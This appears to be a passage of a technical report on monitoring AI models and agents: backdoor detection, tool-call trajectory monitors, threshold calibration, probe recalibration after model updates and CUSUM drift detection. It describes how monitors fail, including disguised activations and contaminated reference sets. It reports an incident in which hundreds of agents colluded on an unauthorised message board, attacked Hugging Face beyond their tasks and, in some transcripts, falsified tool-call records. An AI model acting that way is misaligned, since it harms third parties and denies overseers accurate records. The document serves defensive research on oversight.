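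Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A backdoor must leave normal performance intact to stay unnoticed, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on normal examples. The argument is weaker for harmful behaviour that uses the same parameters as normal work.

They tested the method on language models with backdoors, which replied with one hostile sentence when they met the trigger. In one model, the trigger was a marker in the prompt. In another, it was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its activations look normal. The table gives AUCs for Gemma 2 2B:

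| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Marker, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's occupation | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large, and AUCs were similar on Llama 3.1 8B with the marker backdoor (0.987 to 0.992). But the test was easy, because every triggered response was the same hostile sentence, which a simple text search would have found. The method has not yet achieved such results on harmful responses that read like ordinary ones. Keenan and colleagues also applied it to quirky models and report that it separated the roles, which is closer to this harder problem.

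Functional attribution also takes far more computation than activation-based methods, which typically need to run the model only once per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the cases it flags. This saves computation, but functional attribution then won't check any case the monitor misses, such as one with disguised activations.

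### Normal and abnormal agent runs

An agent also leaves a record of its actions, which a monitor can check without access to the model's weights. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) treats a run as normal if its tool calls follow an order seen in earlier normal runs and each call makes sense given the ones before it.

The TraceAegis monitor was tested on agents including one that reads a patient's symptoms, chooses a hospital department and fetches its checklist. The monitor works out from past runs which tools come first and which are interchangeable. It then splits each run into short units, so that visiting orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order counts as normal. A language model condenses these units into rules, such as sending patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. The monitor flags a run that contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks a rule, for example by sending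 someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

The researchers collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs from this agent, and the same numbers from an agent that handles purchasing requests. In half of the abnormal runs, improper requests or malicious tool responses led to new sequences of calls. The other half kept a familiar sequence but contained a small change that made it inappropriate.

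With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs, compared with 233 when DeepSeek-V3 judged the runs on its own. The published precision and accuracy imply that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 also flagged about 10 of the 300 normal runs. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis caught 280 abnormal runs but flagged about 108 normal ones, so its usefulness depends heavily on the language model.

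In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis also detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. The agent followed a fixed workflow of five stages, which makes a change of order easy to see. Agents that repair software have no fixed order. In the SWE-bench experiment described earlier, one agent's ordinary runs on the same fault soon differed in their searches and edits. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar sequence would raise many false alarms on such work.

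In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on both normal and abnormal runs. They began with expert demonstrations of tasks such as programming and using websites, and a validating model accepted 34,436 of 37,625 as normal. To make an abnormal run, they altered one step and had a language model continue from there. The alteration was a mistake in reasoning or tool use, a pointless detour, or a reason to stop that the agent then ignored. Because they chose the altered step, they knew where each error began. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with 94.5% of these locations.

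The resulting detector, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, reached an F1 score of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model before fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector named the faulty step and correctly described the error in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. When the researchers left all tasks in simulated physical environments out of the training data, the detection score on those tasks fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 83.1%, but the score for locating the error fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

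Detection therefore carried over to new tasks, but the test contained only the kinds of error seen in training. A detector trained on labelled errors may miss new kinds, which measuring distance from a reference set is supposed to catch. Working agents also often take detours and still succeed, and TrajAD's normal runs contain fewer of these detours. If the detector treats every detour as an anomaly, it will raise more false alarms in use than in this test.

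### Moving a detector to another copy

A detector that reads activations should be fitted to the copy of the model it monitors, because the same position in the list of activations can represent different things in different copies. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, would swap their activations without changing the model's answers. Independently trained copies can therefore behave the same way with their activations arranged differently.

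In the example with two activations, the most typical response has values of 5 and 10, and its distance is zero. In a copy with the two positions swapped, the same response would have values of 10 and 5. A detector fitted to the first copy would give it a distance of 11.9, almost twice that of the truly odd response. Real copies may also solve the task in different ways, and rearranging the numbers could not correct for that.

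None of the works discussed here tests a detector on a second model trained with the same recipe. Johnston and colleagues fitted separate detectors to Mistral and Llama, so their results show that detection can work better on one model than on another, but not whether a detector transfers between them. Transfer is more plausible between fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, which probably keep much of its internal structure. In the same experiments, features learned from the original Llama worked about as well on the fine-tuned versions as raw activations did (0.729 against 0.741 with similar distance scores), though the researchers still recalculated the normal distribution for each fine-tuned model.

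Refitting a Mahalanobis detector takes little computation, since the operator only has to run the trusted inputs through the new copy. The operator should also check the new answers, because the new copy may behave badly on an input that the old one handled well. A monitor that reads tool calls can run unchanged on any copy, but it may flag a new copy merely for doing its work in a different order.

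### When most of the reference group misbehaves

All of these methods can fail when harmful behaviour is common in the reference set. Such behaviour became common in July 2026 among agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark, when many of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with access to the agents' transcripts. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

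Simple arithmetic shows why comparison with peers would not have singled out a participant. If a share p of the reference group behaves in some way, the average member of that subgroup can lie at most

√[(1 − p)/p]

standard deviations from the mean of the whole group, however extreme the behaviour. The same limit applies to the Mahalanobis distance with any number of measurements. For 700 of 1,200 agents, the limit is about 0.85. If 90% of a group joins, it is 0.33, while an average agent that stays out can be up to 3 standard deviations from the mean. A monitor that compared these agents with one another would have been more likely to flag those that refused.

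The result depends on the reference group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the participants made up about 2% of them and the limit rises to 6.5, so a monitor that measured the right behaviour could have singled them out. Most comparisons become fairer when the reference cases share the same context, but here the message board was part of that context, so adjusting for it would have hidden the harm.

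The model's own past behaviour might not have been a safe reference either. METR cites a statement by OpenAI that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A baseline recorded in June could therefore have included that behaviour as normal.

The 700 agents were also not 700 independent samples of normal behaviour, because about 95% of those involved were instances of a single research model and they were reading one another's messages. METR's counts are approximate, since it had to rely on other AI agents to analyse most of the transcripts, but they would have to be badly wrong for participation to have been rare among the agents on the board.

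### Consistent and erratic errors

How much this objection matters depends on whether models tend to repeat their errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a consistent part and an erratic part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the intended behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. *Incoherence* here means variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors are entirely erratic.

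Suppose an agent should never delete a file without permission, but does so in a share p of its runs. If a deletion counts as 1 and no deletion as 0, the squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and their sum is p. The incoherence, which is the variance divided by that sum, is therefore 1 − p. An agent that deletes files in 2% of runs has an incoherence of 0.98, and each deletion is 7 standard deviations from its average behaviour. At 90%, the incoherence is 0.1, and a deletion is only 0.33 standard deviations from the average. An anomaly monitor is therefore much better suited to the first agent, although the second does far more damage.

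Hägele and colleagues gave exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were advanced models in the summer of 2025. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on easy tasks, but equally or more incoherent on hard tasks.

This partly helps anomaly detection, because an error that doesn't recur is easier to tell from the model's usual behaviour. But successful runs on long tasks also vary, so an erratic failure may not stand out among them. The measure requires a known right answer, which limits what it can show about hidden aims. The attempts in these tests also did not influence each other. The agents in the July incident worked for days, yet most of those on the board ended up doing the same thing, probably in part because they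 were in contact.

### Fixed limits and a checked reference set

The best reply to the objection is to add a test that does not depend on how common a behaviour is. The operator lists acts that an agent must never commit, such as entering a system outside its task, using credentials it was not given, or falsifying the record of its own actions. The monitor raises an alarm if a run breaks one of these limits or has too high an anomaly score. In July, the first limit would have applied to each of the 700 participants, regardless of how many others had joined.

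Fixed limits cover only the behaviour that someone foresaw. Liu, Ruan and colleagues point out that comprehensive rules take a lot of work to write and still leave gaps, which is why the anomaly score remains useful. The monitor also needs an accurate record of what the agent did. METR found falsified records of tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although all the cases it saw were small tests. A monitor should therefore use records that the agent can't change. TraceAegis, for example, uses logs from a gateway between the agent and its tools, though these help only if the agent can't bypass or alter the gateway.

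The reference set needs the same scrutiny before use. If 5% of the reference cases show a particular harmful behaviour, the formula above limits the average distance of those cases to 4.4. At 20%, the limit is 2, which many monitors would treat as ordinary. New cases of the same kind would get similar scores. Functional attribution tolerates some contamination. Keenan and colleagues report that its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the test cases. But TraceAegis never discards a learned relation between tools, so a single bad run can make a harmful sequence permanently acceptable.

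An operator can apply the fixed limits to every case in the reference set, then have people read a random sample. If the readers find nothing wrong in 59 cases, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the cases in the set are bad. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 clean cases. For a monitor such as TraceAegis, the operator should instead check every distinct sequence of tool calls, because one bad example is enough to do harm.

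A language model can help review transcripts, but it may share the faults it is supposed to find. METR analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an act was malicious or deceptive, though it was plainly both. People should therefore check some of the cases the model has approved and some it has rejected.

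A model may reach a correct answer in a way that the operator would not accept, so a correct answer alone does not make a case trustworthy for mechanistic detection. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their trusted examples must have normal internal processes as well as acceptable outputs, and that such a set may be hard to obtain.

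## Setting the alarm threshold

The alarm threshold should depend on what is being compared. Scores usually differ more between two separately trained copies of a model than between two tests of the same copy, so a drop that is ordinary for a replacement model can be alarming for a model whose weights haven't changed.

### Matching the threshold to the comparison

An alarm threshold should account only for sources of variation that could affect the comparison. When an operator monitors a fixed model, the weights stay the same, so differences between training runs can't explain a change in its behaviour and shouldn't widen the threshold. When a developer replaces the model with a retrained copy, the threshold should include those differences, because one based only on the old model's weekly fluctuations would flag many ordinary replacements.

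The memory-free agents that Reveron-Fonseca trained to find a red ball show how much this matters. The crossed experiment gave variance components of 0.0032 for the copy, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for noise. Suppose each test consists of one attempt on each of 64 maps, the operator knows the baseline mean exactly, and the scores follow a bell curve. If only low scores count as anomalies, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.326 standard deviations below the baseline:

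permitted drop = 2.326 × √(sum of the variances that apply).

| Comparison | Variances that apply | Sum | Standard deviation | Permitted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same copy, same maps | noise/64 | 0.00205 | 4.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Same copy, new maps | (map + interaction + noise)/64 | 0.00376 | 6.1 points | 14.3 points |
| New copy, same maps | copy + (interaction + noise)/64 | 0.00554 | 7.4 points | 17.3 points |
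| New copy, new maps | copy + (map + interaction + noise)/64 | 0.00696 | 8.3 points | 19.4 points |

For the same copy on the same maps, for example, the variance is 0.1313/64, or 0.00205. Its square root is 0.0453, and multiplying this by 2.326 gives an allowed drop of 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. These agents normally succeed on about 38 of the 64 maps, so the alarm would sound at about 31 successes for the same copy on the same maps, and at about 25 for a new copy on new maps.

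The map component doesn't apply when the maps stay the same, because the baseline already includes their difficulty. The interaction applies whenever the copy or the maps change, since a new pairing may suit the agent better or worse than the old one. The baseline for a fixed copy is that copy's own long-run success rate, while the baseline for a new copy is the average for the recipe.

If an operator uses the 17.3-point threshold to watch one copy on the same maps, false alarms fall to about one test in 15,000. However, if a fault lowers the copy's true success rate by 15 points, the monitor catches it in only about 30% of tests, compared with 84% at the 10.5-point threshold. The 10.5-point threshold is too low for judging new copies, because it would flag about 8% of ordinary ones instead of 1%.

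A developer often knows the predecessor's success rate but not the recipe's average. The predecessor may have been better or worse than that average, so the copy and interaction terms count twice. On the same maps, the sum is 2 × 0.0032 + 2 × 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64 = 0.0090, and the permitted drop rises to 22.1 points.

Such a wide threshold would let poor models into service if it were the only test. It tests whether a copy is unusual for its recipe, and a separate minimum can test whether the copy is good enough. If an application needs agents that succeed at least half the time, a copy that succeeds 45% of the time should fail, even if that rate is normal for its recipe.

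Extra testing also helps some comparisons more than others. With ten attempts on each map instead of one, the permitted drop for the same copy on the same maps shrinks from 10.5 to 3.3 points. For a new copy on the same maps, it shrinks only from 17.3 to 14.1, because most of the remaining variation comes from training.

The operator partly decides which variation to allow. Server load rises and falls every day, so the baseline for a fixed model should cover both busy and quiet hours. If the operator wants an alarm when a software update alters the model's answers, the baseline should come from a period with a single version of the software.

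### Thresholds that assume no distribution

Anomaly scores for single responses may not follow a bell curve, particularly among the rare high scores that determine a 1% threshold. A *conformal* threshold avoids the assumption by using only the order of the scores. The operator collects n normal cases, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score at position

⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉,

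where α is the intended false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 cases and a rate of 1%, the position is 198, so the threshold is the second-highest score. With 99 cases it is the highest. With fewer than 99 the position lies beyond the end of the list, and no observed score can serve as a 1% threshold.

The reasoning is the same as for ranking a new copy among earlier ones. If the new case and the n normal cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to hold any rank, so the new one exceeds the threshold at most 1% of the time. Exchangeability fails if the new cases are harder than the old ones, involve different tasks or come from a changed model, and collecting more of the old cases doesn't correct for that.

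Even when the condition holds, the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of normal cases that the operator might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that inferences based on this average guarantee may be "systematically invalid for a large fraction of practitioners" whose calibration data are unlucky. If each operator set the threshold at the highest score among 99 normal cases, about 37% of them would have a true false-alarm rate above 1%, and about 14% would have one above 2%.

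An operator who wants more assurance can ask for a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Suppose the highest of m normal scores is the threshold. It is too low only if none of the m cases came from the top 1% of normal scores, which has a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself m times. This falls to 5% at

m = log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1,

so the operator needs 299 independent normal cases. A rate of 0.1% takes 2,995, while 5% takes 59 and 10% takes only 29.

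A threshold set at the highest score depends on one extreme case. With 473 cases, the second-highest score gives the same assurance that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) presents this way of choosing which ranked score to use as a correction to the ordinary percentile. With 299 cases, the ordinary 99th percentile is the third-highest score, and a threshold set there would have a true false-alarm rate above 1% about 42% of the time.

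*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to set a threshold on a running safety signal for a language model, such as another model's estimate that the output is safe, to limit the risk either on average or with high probability. The average guarantee needs fewer cases and may be enough if the operator recalibrates often. The high-probability guarantee is stronger and suits a threshold that will stay in place for months.

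A monitor that has to work on future copies of a model needs calibration data from several copies. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this for a monitor that predicts how often a partly fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. The paper fits the monitor to two training seeds, tests it on the third, and repeats this until each seed has been left out once, so every test uses a copy the monitor has not seen. The resulting threshold is a predicted misalignment rate of 6%, but three seeds are far too few to support a low false-alarm rate across copies.

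### What counts as one case

The sample sizes above assume independent cases, but it isn't always obvious what counts as a case. An agent may attempt a task ten times, and each attempt may contain many steps. If the operator reviews a task whenever any attempt sets off the monitor, each task is one case.

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten is

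1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If each safe attempt at a task has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 attempts is 64%. If the attempts are identical, they all raise a false alarm or none do, and the chance stays at 5%. The rate for single attempts is therefore not enough to predict the rate for tasks. The operator can instead give each task the highest score among its safe attempts and set the threshold from those maxima.

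Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this method to activation monitors, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The study covers four kinds of prediction:

- whether a user's request involves high stakes;
- whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request;
- whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo benchmark;
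- whether a similar agent will fail a task in a web browser, using ST-WebAgentBench.

Gao set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, each with 95% confidence, before looking at the test results. The table shows the main monitor that used activations alone.

| Prediction | Normal units for calibration | False alarms and detection, 5% limit | False alarms and detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
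| High stakes | 69 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusal | 372 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| Hidden instruction | 100 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| Browser task | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

For the browser tasks, the study had only 23 independent groups of similar tasks to calibrate on. Even with the highest of the 23 scores as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. The method therefore set no threshold at either limit, so the monitor could not raise any alarms. Gao rightly does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

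The high-stakes monitor had barely enough data to set a threshold. With 69 cases, the 5% limit required setting the threshold at the highest score. The monitor then flagged only 1.0% of normal test cases, but it also missed half of the high-stakes ones. A strict guarantee from a small sample can therefore greatly reduce detection.

The hidden-instruction monitor had the opposite problem at the 10% limit, flagging 14 of 75 safe cases (18.7%). Two related monitors flagged 15. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be only about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test used different tasks from the calibration, so safe cases probably scored differently on them. The statistical guarantee was correct for the calibration tasks but did not extend to the test tasks.

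Each hidden-instruction case consisted of ten attempts, and the choice of ten mattered. One monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUC of 0.92 for single attempts, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, a monitor that read the text caught 5 of 14 harmful cases, compared with 2 of 38 when each case had ten attempts. The sets of cases also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts. An operator whose agent makes one attempt at each task can't reuse a threshold calibrated on ten.

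In the study, activation monitors still caught more high-stakes requests and more refusals at the 5% limit than monitors that used only the text, even though the text-based monitor for refusals included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The agent tests used one small model, and the AgentDojo test had 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The results do show that a good AUC is not enough evidence for choosing an alarm threshold, because the AUC averages over many thresholds that an operator would never use.

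### Separate thresholds for different contexts

A company's agent spends 90% of its time on documents and 10% on servers. Suppose its normal anomaly scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both kinds of work, but average 0 for documents and 3 for servers. If the operator pools all the normal scores and looks for the 1% threshold t, it must satisfy

0.9 × P(document score > t) + 0.1 × P(server score > t) = 0.01.

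The solution is about 4.28. With separate thresholds, the operator would instead use 2.33 for documents and 5.33 for servers.

| | Pooled threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal document work flagged | 0.001% | 1% |
| Normal server work flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Document work 3 points above normal, caught | 10% | 75% |
| Server work 3 points above normal, caught | 96% | 75% |

Both choices flag 1% of normal work overall. Under the pooled threshold, almost every false alarm comes from server work, and the monitor misses nine out of ten serious deviations in document work. A document task that scores 3 points above normal looks the same as ordinary server work unless the monitor takes the context into account. The pooled threshold catches more deviations in server work, but only because it also flags a tenth of normal server tasks.

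Gao's hidden-instruction test had a similar imbalance. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of all safe cases but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Both of its false alarms came from the 14 safe Slack cases. With only two alarms, the true Slack rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%, so the operator would need more data before setting a Slack threshold.

*DriftGuard* (2026) reports an example from toxic comment moderation in which the overall measure of change was 0.08, far below its alarm threshold of 0.30, while the rate of identity attacks rose by 3.3 percentage points. A separate monitor for that rate raised an alarm. The example is weaker than it looks because the separate monitor had a much lower threshold, 0.5 percentage points, and different thresholds could have changed which monitor responded. It still shows that an overall measure can fail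 to raise an alarm when one type of content changes.

Industrial monitoring also has to account for context. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes plants in which mirrors heat molten salt. A low surface temperature is normal while the equipment warms up but may indicate a failure when the plant is producing power, so the monitor judges each thermal image in light of the preceding ones. The monitor performed worse at a plant it had not been trained on, and training on both plants brought no improvement.

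Useful contexts for a language model include the type of task, the language, the tools available and the length of the conversation. The operator should choose them before looking at the alarms. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a real fault by inventing a context in which it is normal.

### Contexts with too few normal cases

Every extra context requires its own calibration data. If server work makes up a tenth of the traffic, collecting 299 normal server cases takes about 3,000 cases in all. The 95% confidence applies to each context separately, so with 20 contexts and independent calibration sets, the chance that at least one context exceeds its intended rate can be as high as 64%. To have 95% confidence in all 20 at once, the operator would need 597 cases in each.

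One solution is to accept a higher false-alarm rate in contexts with little traffic. Fifty-nine cases are enough to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. That rate may be acceptable in a context with 40 cases a week, where it would produce about two false alarms.

Another option is to subtract each context's average from its scores and pool what remains. In the agent example, subtracting 3 from every server score would make the two distributions identical, so a threshold of 2.33 would work for both. Estimating an average takes far fewer cases than estimating a 1% tail. If the server average were estimated from only 20 cases, the false-alarm rate for servers would average about 1.2% instead of 1%. The method relies on both kinds of work having the same spread. If the standard deviation for servers were 1.5, the adjusted threshold would flag about 6% of normal server work.

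An operator can also merge a small context with a larger one whose scores look similar, but a small sample may look similar by chance. For example, if 15 cases in each of two languages have the same average score, that is little evidence that the languages have similar extreme scores.

If none of these is reasonable, people should review the cases, or the agent should have fewer permissions in that context. Leaving the threshold undefined with no other safeguard would make rare contexts the least monitored part of the system. The fixed limits on an agent's actions still apply because they need no calibration.

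Estievenart and colleagues' monitor has two thresholds. It treats scores below the lower one as normal, treats scores above the higher one as anomalous, and sends anything in between to a human expert. Their method tests many pairs of thresholds on labelled data and keeps those that limit the chosen risk, such as the false-alarm rate, to at most 10% with 90% confidence. From these it selects the pair with the lowest sum of missed-anomaly, false-alarm and referral rates. If no pair qualifies, the monitor sends everything to the expert.

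The false-alarm rate stayed under control over five to six months of data from two plants, with few referrals. The formal guarantee is less certain than that result suggests, because the researchers used the same labelled set to decide when to stop training the detector and to calibrate the thresholds, and because images taken minutes apart are unlikely to be independent.

### When to rebuild the baseline

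A threshold set using one model's normal scores can fail when that model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that detect harmful prompts from a model's activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates between public models, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

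The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.917 to 0.911. A later update to the instruction-following version instead reduced the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.005.

The AUC misses such changes because it depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update moves the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold flags

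P(Z > (2.33 − 0.8)/1.2) = 10%,

where Z follows a standard bell curve. If the scores of harmful prompts move in the same way, their order relative to harmless ones stays the same, and so does the AUC.

Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread explained most of the damage. In 57 of 63 further comparisons, these two numbers accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. They did so in 17 of the 22 comparisons where the rate had moved noticeably.

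An operator can detect a change in the false-alarm rate without new labels by running the harmless prompts from the original calibration through the updated model and counting how many cross the old threshold. Across many layers of the models, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check for a large fall in AUC identified only 2%. The count also correctly cleared 89% of the other cases.

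The same prompts can then be used to reset the threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, resetting it on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%. However, resetting the threshold did not always restore detection. After the Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 40% before the update.

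Recent live traffic is a riskier source for the new threshold because it contains an unknown share of harmful prompts. One method that Shire and Kim tested flags the same share of traffic after the update as before. When harmful prompts grew from 1% to 5% of traffic, its threshold rose too far, and on one dataset the probe caught only 21% to 23% of them. Stored prompts also need to be kept free of harmful ones. If ten of 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts are harmful and score above all the rest, a threshold set to flag 1% of the prompts ends up above the score of every truly harmless one.

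Researchers disagree about how much has to be rebuilt. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers with every model update. In its experiments, the classifiers failed when artificial changes to their inputs reached about 1% to 2%. In the Shire and Kim experiment, a new threshold was often enough, because the probes still ranked prompts well.

Whether a monitor still works after a model update probably depends on the kind of update and on what the monitor detects. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, but in 43% to 54% after different forms of LoRA fine-tuning. It fell in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information and in only 8% for probes that separate dangerous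 requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan recommends checking monitors after any fine-tuning. They are worth checking after quantisation too, since a steady AUC doesn't show that the threshold still works.

Most of the updates that Shire and Kim studied continued the training of an existing model, so their results may not apply to a copy trained from scratch. The developer should refit the monitor for such a copy before setting a threshold.

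A change in how a model is served may not require a new threshold. When Shire and Kim ran an unchanged Mistral model on a different type of processor, its activations were exactly the same at only one of 17 layers, yet the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' measure of internal links varied about as much between processor types as between training seeds. The operator should therefore run the stored cases under the old and new conditions and rebuild the baseline only if the scores differ by more than their usual noise.

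Other software may also depend on the monitor's scores. If one team blocks requests above a score of 0.9 and another sends those above 0.7 for review, resetting a single threshold helps only one of them. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to adjust a security detector's whole range of scores at each retraining so that every score keeps the same false-alarm rate. On one test set, the error was at most 2.3% of the intended rate for rates from 10% to 0.1%, and 7.2% for a rate of 0.01%. Estimating such a low rate directly requires a very large sample, because 10,000 normal cases would produce only one false alarm on average.

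When a developer replaces a model, they should first compare the new copy with the old baseline, using the wider threshold for new copies and the separate minimum for acceptable performance. If the copy passes, the developer should then set a new baseline for it, and later tests can use the narrower threshold for a fixed model.

That threshold has to shrink gradually, because the new mean is uncertain when it comes from only a few tests. If the mean comes from w earlier tests on the same maps, the noise variance is multiplied by 1 + 1/w. For the ball-finding agents, the permitted drop would be 14.9 points after one test and 11.8 after four, approaching 10.5 as more tests are added.

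An alarm alone is a poor reason to rebuild the baseline. If a fault has lowered the refusal rate from 92% to 86%, a new baseline of 86% will silence the alarm and leave the fault in place. The operator should first find the cause and either fix it or decide the new behaviour is acceptable.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for safety classifiers. After an alarm, the operator records the current mix of traffic, collects labelled examples with that mix, and trains an update. The operator puts the update into service only if, on examples not used to train it, it catches about as many harmful requests and blocks about as few harmless ones as before the traffic changed. The operator waits until the update is in service before adding the new type of attack to the reference mix and recalibrating the monitor.

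## False alarms and slow drift in continuous monitoring

A threshold that is right for one test can be wrong for a monitor that repeats the test every day, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ = 97%.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. Suppose the chat assistant's staff now measure its refusal rate daily, and on ordinary days it has a mean of 92% and a standard deviation of one point. To cut the chance of any false alarm in a year to 1%, they would have to move the threshold from 2.3 to 4.0 points below the mean. If a fault then lowered the true rate to 90.5%, the monitor would take almost six months on average to raise an alarm, instead of five days.

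### Adding up small shortfalls

A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one day to the next. It keeps a running total,

total today = max(0, total yesterday + baseline − today's rate − allowance),

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. The allowance is usually half the size of the smallest change worth detecting, and it pulls the total back towards zero on ordinary days. In this invented series, the baseline is 92%, the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 5. A fault lowers the true rate to 90.5% from day 4.

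| Day | Refusal rate | Shortfall minus allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 91.1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 92.8% | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 90.6% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 90.1% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 91.3% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 90.0% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 90.4% | 1.1 | 5.1 (alarm) |

No day was more than two points below the baseline, so even the original single-day threshold would have raised no alarm.

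If daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 930 days. A single-day threshold set 3.07 points below the mean raises false alarms equally often. The table compares how many days each takes, on average, to detect a lasting fall.

| Fall in the true rate | Single-day threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 197 | 38 |
| 1 point | 52 | 10 |
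| 1.5 points | 17 | 6 |
| 4 points | 1.2 | 2 |

The single-day threshold is faster only for large falls, so an operator may want to run both and accept slightly more false alarms.

CUSUM is hard to improve on when the operator knows how the scores behave before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that no detector can beat certain lower bounds on the delay, and that CUSUM approaches these bounds as false alarms become very rare. The paper trains a network to supply the scores when their distributions are unknown, and uses it to find where in an answer a language model starts to hallucinate. Among the cases it caught, the learned CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onset, against 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate.

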